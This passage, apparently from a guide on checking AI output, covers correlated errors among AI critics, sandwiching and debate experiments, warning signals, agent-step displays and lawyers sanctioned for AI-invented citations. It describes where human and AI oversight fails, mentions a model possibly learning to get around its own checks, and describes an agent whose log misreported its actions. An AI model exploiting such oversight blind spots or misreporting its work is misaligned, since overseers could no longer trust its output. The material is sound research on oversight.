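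Even when the critic and the reviewer miss the same flawed answers, their false alarms add up. Suppose the critic flags 45 of the 900 sound answers and the reviewer flags 90. If the two sets of flags are unrelated, about 130 sound answers get at least one flag. With the 76 flawed answers caught, about 206 answers need a second look, slightly more than the lawyer can read.

AI systems are likely to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they chose independently among three equally tempting wrong answers, they would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that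 models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, after adjusting for their accuracy.

AI models also tend to make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. Correlations between human forecasters typically range from 0.1 to 0.3.

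These studies measured models' answers, but a model that would make a mistake itself may still spot it in someone else's work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested critics directly by having models review 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. According to Song's records, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of them.

One review by the Claude model that produced the work and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two separate reviews by the Claude model found 64 (42.7%). The outside model helped, but perhaps only because it was a better reviewer. On the 145 errors that Song could compare, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, was no better than the Claude model reviewing its own work.

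The two reviews in the mixed pair still tended to miss the same errors. One found 56 errors and the other found 64. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have had about 54 missed errors in common, but they had 65. The outside models also raised false alarms of their own, such as claims that a real feature of a Claude tool did not exist.

Song's figures are rough because a program matched the comments to the planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The 56.7% is also the best result among several pairings of the same reviews, the lowest of which was 44.7%. The evidence supports choosing a capable critic first, and preferring one from another model family when two are equally good. Trębacz and colleagues face the same problem at OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. They watch for signs that it has learned to get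 around its own checks, and so far haven't seen any.

AI reviewers seem to overlap more with each other than with people. In the study by Kim and colleagues, when one criticism was picked at random from each of two reviewers, the two made the same point 21% of the time for two AI reviewers, 5% for an AI reviewer and a human, and 3% for two humans. Part of this gap arises because the human reviews were longer, which made a random pair less likely to match. But a single AI reviewer raised 27% of a given human's criticisms and another human raised 26%, so adding an AI reviewer to a human expert diversified the criticisms about as much as adding a second human expert. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no human counterpart, and 82% of those were correct.

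That result may not hold for a non-expert checking the contract clause. If the assistant misstates a point of law, a critic trained on similar text may accept it, and a reviewer who doesn't know the law has no reason to object. Giving the critic a legal database would help more than adding a second critic that relies on its training, because the first critic could then check the claim against the database.

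An office can measure how often its critic and reviewer miss the same errors by planting known errors and having each check for them separately. Suppose the critic finds 60 of 100 planted errors and the reviewer finds 40. If both miss about 24, their misses look unrelated, but if both miss closer to 40, the second check is adding little. The reviewer needs to work without seeing the critic's comments, because people who have read a critique may stop looking for other errors. With only 20 planted errors, the two cases would differ by about three joint misses, which could easily be luck.

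## Non-experts who review with AI help

A critic's comment is useful to a non-expert reviewer only if the reviewer can tell whether it is right. Someone who doesn't know contract law has little more reason to believe the critic than to believe the assistant. Researchers on scalable oversight, the study of how people can judge AI output that they couldn't judge unaided, start from this problem. They expect AI systems to surpass experts too, so asking a lawyer won't always be enough. Much of their work offers reviewers help during the review rather than training them beforehand. The reviewer might question the AI system, read arguments on both sides, or see a warning on a doubtful answer. If this worked, an office could do without the training course and most of the lawyer's hours.

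### Sandwiching

Such help is hard to test on questions that nobody can answer, because nobody can score the results. Researchers instead use a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose questions that specialists can answer but that laypeople and the AI system often get wrong. The laypeople answer with the AI system's help, and the researchers use the specialists' answers only for scoring. The design is called sandwiching because the AI system's ability lies between that of the laypeople and that of the specialists. If the help makes laypeople nearly as accurate as specialists, it might also work on questions that even specialists can't answer.

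*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tried the design on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension, here with a time limit. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong. With its help, they did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. The result was encouraging because Bowman and colleagues regarded a simple chat as a trivial form of help. The assistant is long out of date, but how the participants outperformed it is still relevant.

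### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed Bowman and colleagues' data. On the factual questions, participants who reached the right answer had sent the assistant 4.5 messages on average, and those who reached a wrong one had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If participants had been exposing the assistant's errors by questioning it, those who answered correctly should have sent more messages.

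Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants used a simpler strategy of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the assistant's. The data can't prove this, because people probably talk longer about harder questions and get more of those wrong anyway. The reading questions showed no such pattern, so something else may have helped there.

The strategy does beat the model, up to a point. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model gets a share m right, regardless of which ones the reviewer knows. The reviewer's score is then

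k + (1 − k) × m

which is k × (1 − m) better than the model's own. A reviewer who knows 20% of the answers and uses a model that is right 70% of the time gets 76%, a gain of six points. If the model is right 95% of the time, the gain is one point.

In practice the gain should shrink faster than that, because a better model is likely to know most of what an ordinary person knows. Its remaining errors will then concern things the reviewer doesn't know either, so the reviewer will accept them. In the office example, a reviewer who knew a fifth of the subject would catch 20 of the 100 flawed answers if the errors were spread evenly, but none if every error concerned a point of law they had never heard of. So reviewers can score well in a sandwiching test entirely because of what they already knew, without any skill at judging answers.

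### Checking answers in unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on subjects that laypeople rarely know. In one, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, the artificial language mentioned earlier. Participants gave a first answer, questioned an OpenAI model and then answered again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The instructions included tips from Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as restarting the chat and asking again to see whether the model contradicted itself.

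Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model. On the questions the model got wrong, they reached the right answer in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%. In 20 of those 72, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. These 40 cases involved real checking, but it wouldn't work on a model whose wrong answers were consistent.

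Half of the participants could also read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. They did no better overall than the other participants, but did better on the questions the model got wrong. They also moved less toward the model's answer in general, so part of that improvement may have come from being warier of the model.

The other experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done a small version of the task carefully, and gave them 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%.

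Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 others, but the group was small and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. A long answer usually contains several true statements, and a reviewer who confirms a few of them may trust the conclusion more even though the error is elsewhere. A bonus of $15 per correct answer, offered to later participants, didn't prevent the increase in confidence. An office that told non-experts to look answers up could therefore spend 20 minutes on each one and become more confident in the wrong ones.

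Both experiments used old models and simple help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution in *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version of the paper, that these results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. But they argue that any method should have to beat simply accepting the model's answer.

### Trust and discrimination

AI help can change a reviewer's trust, so that they accept more or fewer answers overall, or improve their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones. A simple measure of discrimination is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who flags answers at random has a gap of zero, however many they flag. The invented reviewer in the office example has a gap of 30 points.

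In an experiment for *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people without professional experience in the car trade whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. The simplest display gave only the system's verdict. The fullest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, each with an explanation.

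| Display | Wrong advice rejected (catch rate) | Right advice rejected (false-alarm rate) | Gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 43.8% | 32.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 35.4% | 22.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

The richer display improved people's decisions because they agreed with the AI more often and the AI was usually right. The display hardly changed their ability to spot a bad verdict. If they had always agreed with the AI, they would have done even better, with 75% correct.

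Much of the effect came from cases in which the two separate verdicts matched. People took the match as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts matched. In ordinary use, a match may be some evidence that the AI is right, but an office can't assume that it is. If a new review screen makes staff more accurate, the office should check whether they are catching more errors or just approving more answers.

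### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. One might argue that a contract clause is enforceable and the other that it isn't. They reply to each other for several rounds, and the judge picks a winner. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend against a capable opponent than a true one. A judge who would never have looked up a cited precedent might still notice that one side couldn't answer an objection to it.

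A false argument may persuade a layperson better than a true one. The debaters are also usually copies of the same model, so an error they share may go unchallenged.

Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser assigned to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. This puts the adviser at a disadvantage, because a judge who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't see. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% with a single human adviser. With AI systems, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for a single adviser. The AI debaters quoted little evidence, and the single AI adviser was bad at arguing for a wrong answer, which made it less likely to mislead judges.

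More recent models argue better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half were skeptical. The advisers and debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and judges could question them. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

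Debate also seems to have helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones. With a single adviser, judges overall rejected about 37% of wrong advice and 16% of right advice, a gap of 21 points. In a debate between a right side and a wrong side, 70% accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 40 points. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. For skeptical judges, debate's advantage was smaller and could be due to chance.

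*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and largest of these studies with human judges. It used ten little-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater, and 507 people took part across five experiments. In the main one, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

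The gain from debate looks larger than it is because the judges began below the 50% expected from guessing. Many of them held a mistaken belief about the topic, and guessing at random would have produced about half of the gain. Their final score was not far above 50%. When Carro and colleagues instead asked judges about a related question after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the change was not statistically significant in their own test. The best human result, 65.3%, came from combining several judges' decisions in a weighted vote, which takes more people per question.

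As a judge, GPT-5.2 was right on about 85% of these questions before a debate and 90% after one. Claude Sonnet 4 also started at about 85% but fell to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. On topics like these, an office would get better answers from a second AI model than from a layperson who had read a debate, although the second model could make the same errors as the first.

Better debaters may not solve the problem either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight methods by Engels and colleagues. For a given difference in strength between the overseer and the system, debate worked best, but all four methods worked less well as the system grew stronger.

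Suppose the office used debate on its 1,000 answers, and its judges were right about 70% of both the sound and the flawed answers, matching the overall accuracy of Rahman and colleagues' judges. They would catch 70 flawed answers, compared with the untrained reviewer's 40, but they would also reject 270 sound ones, three times as many as the reviewer. Judges who knew that the assistant was usually right might reject fewer sound answers, but would then probably catch fewer errors. Each session in that experiment took about 11 minutes, slightly longer than the ten minutes the example allows for a lawyer's review. Debate would therefore not reduce total working time, and it would save expert time only if the lawyer didn't have to read all 340 rejected answers.

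### Warning signals

A simpler form of help tells the reviewer how far to trust each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The rating and the light came from averaging three language models from different families.

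The physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial of trained physicians, planted errors in half of the cases lowered scores by about 14 points. If they had the same effect here, the signals recovered roughly half of the loss.

ChatGPT's test score is the same for every case, so it can only raise or lower trust in general. The traffic light changes from case to case, so it can help physicians tell right answers from wrong ones if it is red more often on the wrong ones. The physicians in the treatment group saw both signals, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they don't show whether the signals helped mainly on the wrong recommendations.

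The planted errors may have made the traffic light look better than it would in daily use. The three models behind it are likely to flag a mistake a researcher inserted, but they may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own. The light could then turn green on a wrong answer, which could do more harm than showing no light.

### Citations

Many AI assistants now cite sources, which reviewers can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this kind of checking with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with the passages it cited. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed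 23 right ones to wrong.

How they reacted depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported the AI's answer:

| | No passage seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The citations helped physicians separate good answers from bad ones. On questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But once a physician believed that a passage supported the AI's answer, they often switched to it even when it was wrong. They switched in 77% of the cases where the AI was right and 65% of those where it was wrong.

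The wrong answers that reviewers missed tended to come with passages that were about the right disease or drug but didn't prove the answer. For the contract clause, the equivalent is a real precedent about a similar clause that doesn't settle whether this one is enforceable. A non-expert would presumably find that gap harder to notice than a physician would in a passage about dermatology. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that show whether a source proves an answer or is only about the same subject.

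The lower row of the table covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are rough. The researchers also didn't vary the citations at random. A physician already convinced by the AI's answer may have been more likely to see support in the passages, in which case the citations would be less to blame. And because every physician saw citations, we can't tell from the study how much of the overall gain came from them rather than from the AI's answer or a second chance to think.

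### Highlighting possible errors

The consulting firm Accenture and researchers at MIT tested color-coding as a way to direct reviewers to particular sentences. According to Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, 140 of Accenture's research professionals had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries from ChatGPT's output. According to Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, purple text matched the prompt, internal databases or public information, orange text might be untrue, and blue text listed points from the prompt that the output had left out. One group saw all three colors, one saw only orange and blue, and one saw none.

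People who saw all three colors found more errors and omissions than people who saw none, but they took longer. The researchers thought the two problem colors struck the best balance between accuracy and speed. This fits the difference between trust and discrimination. Orange gives the reviewer a reason to doubt a particular sentence. Purple mostly reassures the reviewer, but a sentence can use all the right terms and still be false.

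It is hard to judge how much the highlighting helped, because neither Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, nor Stackpole says how many errors each group found or how often people removed correct text. Chakraborty also calls the highlighting part of a "hypothetical tool", whereas MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* refers to a tool that Accenture's innovation center developed. The difference matters because a working highlighter is an automated critic that misses some errors and flags some correct text. If the researchers placed the marks knowing where the errors were, the experiment shows how people respond to accurate marks, not how well such a tool would perform.

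Afterward, people who had worked with highlighting were no more likely than the others to say they were more aware of which errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this as a sign that users overestimate their ability to spot errors. It could also mean that they relied on the highlighting to find errors and learned nothing from it, in which case the benefit would disappear as soon as the office switched it off.

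## Making the task narrower and the output easier to check

Highlighting and debate help a reviewer answer a question but don't make the question itself easier. The worker with the contract clause still has to decide whether a court would enforce it. The office could instead change the AI system's task so that the reviewer has an easier question to answer.

The argument for narrowing the task is that broad tasks make output hard to check. An answer about whether a contract clause would hold up in court can be wrong about the clause's wording, the rest of the contract or the case law. If the AI is asked just to quote the termination clause, there are only a few ways it can go wrong.

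This argument holds only if checking takes much less time than doing the work. It does for the quotation, since finding a clause in a 40-page contract may take half an hour, while confirming a quotation with a page number takes a minute. By Lijo's formula from the first section, if narrowing the task cuts the average time needed to find an error from five minutes to one, a reviewer who spends two and a half minutes on each answer finds 92% of the errors instead of 39%. Checking an answer about enforceability saves little time, because a lawyer who does it properly repeats most of the research.

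The argument also depends on the pieces adding up to the whole. Even if each of ten quotations is right 99% of the time, all ten will be right only about 90% of the time. More careful checking can reduce that problem, but it can't help if all ten quotations are accurate and the assistant left out an eleventh clause that overrides one of them.

### Smaller tasks, visible steps and fixed formats

The simplest method is to limit what the AI may do, as Utah's prescription pilot does by ruling out new prescriptions.

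Limits can also apply to an AI agent's actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent needs the user's approval before it does anything irreversible, such as paying for museum tickets. The approval step prevents a purchase for the wrong day only if the user notices that the date is wrong.

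Another method is to split the work into steps that each produce something a person can look at. The assistant might list the clauses that affect termination, quote each one and then summarize what it requires. A reviewer who finds a misquotation can stop before reading the summary. But the steps have to cover what matters, and they didn't when Xu and colleagues split up the deception questions.

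A fixed format makes gaps easier to see. The assistant could fill in a form with the notice period, the contract's exact words and the page number, writing "not found" for anything it can't find. Software can then check whether the quoted words appear in the contract. Jarmak recommends exact rules for this kind of check because using a language model adds variation without useful judgment.

### Attaching a test or a source to each claim

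For work that doesn't fit a form, Jarmak suggests listing the claims a reviewer has to establish and pairing each with something that could show it to be wrong, such as a test or a record of what a program did. An explanation counts only if it makes such a check possible, and any claim without a check goes on a list for experts to judge. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people did more checking when it was easier or the stakes were higher.

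The wording of the approval question matters too. A reviewer can tick a box for "Have you reviewed this?" without opening the cited case, but they have to open it to say which sentence supports the assistant's claim.

A test or source is weaker evidence when the AI system being checked has supplied it. In *Position*, an essay on AI coding tools, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that programmers rarely write tests before asking an AI system for code, so the system often writes both the tests and the code. If it has misunderstood the request, the code can pass a test that contains the same misunderstanding. The programmer then has to check the code and also whether the tests match what they wanted. Tests that people write once and reuse still save work.

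The same problem affects an assistant that chooses the sources for its own answer. In the dermatology experiment, for example, cited passages often persuaded physicians to accept wrong answers.

### What people miss when an agent shows its steps

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested showing users an AI agent's steps in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI's standard display, which lists the agent's actions with summaries and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

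Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. One participant saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

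The display was detailed, but participants found it long and repetitive. It could also be wrong. In another task, the agent's log showed three items added to a food order when the agent had added two, and the participant believed the log.

The second study compared three shorter displays. Participants saw the agent's finished answer and judged whether it was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers not accepted | Average time |
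|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 8% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written summary linked to screenshots | 52% | 17% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 0% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages that mistake, because a plan can look sensible even when a step was carried out badly. The checklist directs attention to whether the answer meets each requirement. However, the catch rates come from only 23 judgments per display, and the tasks differed between displays, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier.

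For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. Each requirement had a mark showing whether the agent had met it, and clicking it led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

Participants correctly judged 35 of the 48 answers (72.9%) with the standard display and 37 (77.1%) with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers that people using the standard display had rejected.

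With the new display, participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the standard display. Those who missed an error were more confident, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6. With 12 participants, the study can't rule out a modest effect on accuracy in either direction. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

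The researchers prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check mark even when the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. A checklist written by an AI system could have the same flaw and introduce new mistakes. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

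### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

An office can have reviewers answer a narrow question, such as whether a contract allows termination without cause, before they see the assistant's answer, so that it can't sway their own. Jarmak cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants, in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance, which explanations had failed to do. People dislike the extra step, so Jarmak advises recording how often they bypass it.

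Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a method in which a person and an AI system answer the same question independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

The researchers compared this method with showing people the AI's advice, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments. The questions included whether a skin lesion was cancerous and whether a video was fake. The researchers simulated the method by combining answers that people had given without AI, rather than testing it live.

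Keeping the judgments separate was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a combined estimate of 4.45 points. This approach needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

Although the separate method was more accurate on average, it has a drawback for an office that mainly wants to catch errors. It was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Its average was higher because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those accuracy differences held, the office would wrongly reject about 94 fewer of its 900 sound answers but let through about 12 more of the 100 flawed ones.

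This happened because people who saw advice that contradicted their own answer usually kept their answer. They adopted the AI's advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right, but rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The second person in the separate method sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. People also tended to make mistakes on the cases the AI got wrong.

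The choice of second person matters a lot. If the first person is right a share a of the time, the AI a share m and the second person a share t, and their errors are unrelated, the method's accuracy on yes-or-no questions is

a × m + t × [a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × m]

Suppose the office's non-experts are right 70% of the time and the assistant 90%. If a second non-expert settles disagreements between the first and the assistant, accuracy is 86.8%, lower than the 90% from accepting every AI answer. If a lawyer who is right 90% of the time settles them instead, accuracy is 93.6%. The lawyer would have to decide 340 of the 1,000 questions, and would never see the 30 that the non-expert and the assistant both got wrong. That number will be higher if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

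Berger and colleagues' data also support giving tiebreaks to the strongest people. The least accurate participants did 17 points better with a strong second person than with AI advice, but slightly worse with a weak one. In one dataset, about fake hotel reviews, people without AI were right only 51% of the time, and the separate method did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of the comparisons. Laypeople judging contract law may not be much more accurate than people without AI were on the hotel reviews.

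### Invented cases in court filings

Legal citations already have most of the features this approach requires. A citation to a published American case gives the volume, series and page where the case appears, so someone without legal training can often find out in a minute whether it exists. Lawyers nevertheless keep filing briefs that cite cases invented by AI systems.

According to Judge Failla in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a defendant's lawyer in a New York trademark case filed a brief in June 2025 that was full of false citations. Another defendant's lawyer reported at least 13 cases that didn't exist and eight real cases that didn't contain the words quoted from them. The lawyer who filed the brief blamed the cost of a legal database, but later filed another brief citing a nonexistent appeals court decision. Looking up that citation would have led to the middle of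 an unrelated criminal appeal.

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked its citations himself. The court found that 14 of the 60 cases in the brief didn't exist. In February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment because of the lawyer's conduct, so his client lost the case. In October, she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the errors.

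Even an easy check may not get done. In March 2026, a federal appeals court admonished a lawyer whose brief cited two nonexistent cases, and noted that tools such as Westlaw have made checking citations easier than ever (Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026)). The opposing lawyers had missed them too. The false citations supported a legal standard that nobody disputed, so the other side had little reason to look. Reviewers can also run out of time. In a Delaware case, one of the lawyers responsible said he had received the brief at the last minute (Keckley's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026)). An office can avoid relying on anyone's suspicion or free time by having software look up every citation before a document goes out.

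Confirming that a cited case exists doesn't show that it supports the claim. In the New York case, the lawyer defended his citation of a nonexistent case with a screenshot of a real one that had a similar name. Failla read the real case and found that it was about credit reporting and never mentioned the New York law in question.

Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) describes a harder example from Delaware. A partner filed a brief containing invented quotations, which a paralegal's citation check had missed. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. This made the remaining errors harder to find, because anyone can search a decision for quoted words, but checking a description requires reading and understanding the decision.

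The court fined the partner $2,500 (Krebs, 2026, *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*). According to a newsletter article, the firm had trained more than 200 people in AI use and the partner chaired its AI subcommittee (Goble, 2026, *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name*).

### What narrowing costs

People still need answers to the questions that an office stops asking its assistant. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 questions concern enforceability and a lawyer needs half an hour to answer each one from scratch. That takes 150 hours, close to the 167 hours the lawyer would need to review all 1,000 AI answers. If the office doesn't pay for that time, staff may guess, or ask an AI assistant on their own phones, where nobody checks the answer.

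The errors that get through will also be the ones that the format doesn't show. If 30 of the office's 100 flawed answers cited invented cases, an automatic lookup could catch all 30. The other 70 would go out with citations that had passed a check, and readers might trust them more, just as the participants who saw green check marks were more confident in wrong answers. A label such as "these cases exist" would be less misleading than "citations verified".

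Forms can also leave out information that matters. A contract form with a box for the notice period may have no place for a later amendment that changed it. The office can test for this by planting omissions as well as wrong entries in the forms that staff review, and can then add a box for whatever they keep missing. Each new box makes the review take longer.

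## Cost and remaining errors compared

A longer form, a training course and an hour with a lawyer all cost money, and each leaves some errors in place. An office can compare them only if it puts a price on the errors as well as on the checking. For one output, the total cost is

R + T/N + a × A + p × (1 − c) × H

*R* is the price of the review. *T* is the cost of training the reviewer, and *N* is the number of outputs the reviewer checks before the skill fades or the reviewer leaves. *a* is the average number of false alarms per output, and *A* is the cost of dealing with each one. In the last term, *p* is the flaw rate and *c* is the catch rate. *H* is how much worse it is to use a flawed output than to catch and fix it, since somebody also has to fix the errors that the reviewer catches.

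### When training and expert review pay

Suppose a non-expert review costs $5 per output and an expert review costs $20. Suppose also that 20 hours of training cost $1,000, including the reviewer's pay, and raise the reviewer's catch rate from 40% to 55%. These prices and catch rates are invented, but the 15-point gain matches the French workshop's effect on how often students accepted incomplete prompts.

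As before, one output in ten is flawed. If an error does $200 of harm, the untrained reviewer's missed errors cost 0.1 × 0.6 × $200 = $12 per output, and the trained reviewer's cost $9. Training saves $3 per output and pays for itself after 334 outputs. That is about seven working days for someone who checks outputs full time at ten minutes each, and about eight months for someone who checks two a day. The evidence on whether the skill lasts covers only two days, so the case for training is much stronger for the full-time checker.

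An expert who catches 80% of the flawed outputs costs $15 more per output than the untrained reviewer and catches 0.04 more errors per output. The expert is cheaper only if an error does more than $375 of harm ($15 / 0.04). Compared with a reviewer who has already been trained, the expert catches only 0.025 more errors per output, so the break-even point rises to $600.

These figures leave out false alarms, which can undo the benefit of training. If a lawyer spends ten minutes, or $20, on each false alarm, the course would lose its whole $3 advantage per output by adding 150 false alarms per 1,000 outputs. The four-minute text that the Estonian students read would have added about 160. A 20-hour course ought to add fewer.

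### The options side by side

The table below shows the cost of each option for the same 1,000 answers, 100 of which are flawed. Every false alarm costs $20, and the cost of the course is spread over 1,000 outputs. The routed lawyer reads the 200 answers flagged by a signal and catches 48 of the 60 that are flawed. The critic costs $1 an answer, catches 60 flawed answers and raises 45 false alarms. In the last row, the lawyer answers the 300 questions about enforceability from scratch at $60 each. A non-expert checks the other 700, which are simple quotations, and catches 92% of the errors.

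| Who checks | Cost of checking, per output | Remaining errors | Total at $50 harm per error | Total at $200 | Total at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 100 | $5.00 | $20.00 | $100.00 |
| Untrained non-expert | $6.80 | 60 | $9.80 | $18.80 | $66.80 |
| Trained non-expert | $7.80 | 45 | $10.05 | $16.80 | $52.80 |
| Lawyer, every answer | $20.00 | 20 | $21.00 | $24.00 | $40.00 |
| Lawyer, 200 routed answers | $4.00 | 52 | $6.60 | $14.40 | $56.00 |
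| Critic alone | $1.90 | 40 | $3.90 | $9.90 | $41.90 |
| Critic and untrained non-expert | $8.60 | 24 | $9.80 | $13.40 | $32.60 |
| Critic and lawyer, every answer | $21.00 | 8 | $21.40 | $22.60 | $29.00 |
| Narrower task, lawyer does the rest | $21.50 | 6 | $21.80 | $22.70 | $27.50 |

If each error costs $200, having a lawyer read every output costs more than not checking, because the lawyer charges $20 per output and prevents 0.08 errors, which saves only $16. If each error costs $1,000, the same review saves $80 per output, and the options that leave the fewest errors have the lowest total cost.

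The critic looks best at low and moderate harm because it is cheap, but that ranking depends on an invented catch rate of 60%. When Alharbi told two AI models exactly what to compare in research papers, they still found only 22% of the planted errors. A critic with that catch rate would cost the office about $17.50 an output at $200 an error, slightly more than the trained reviewer.

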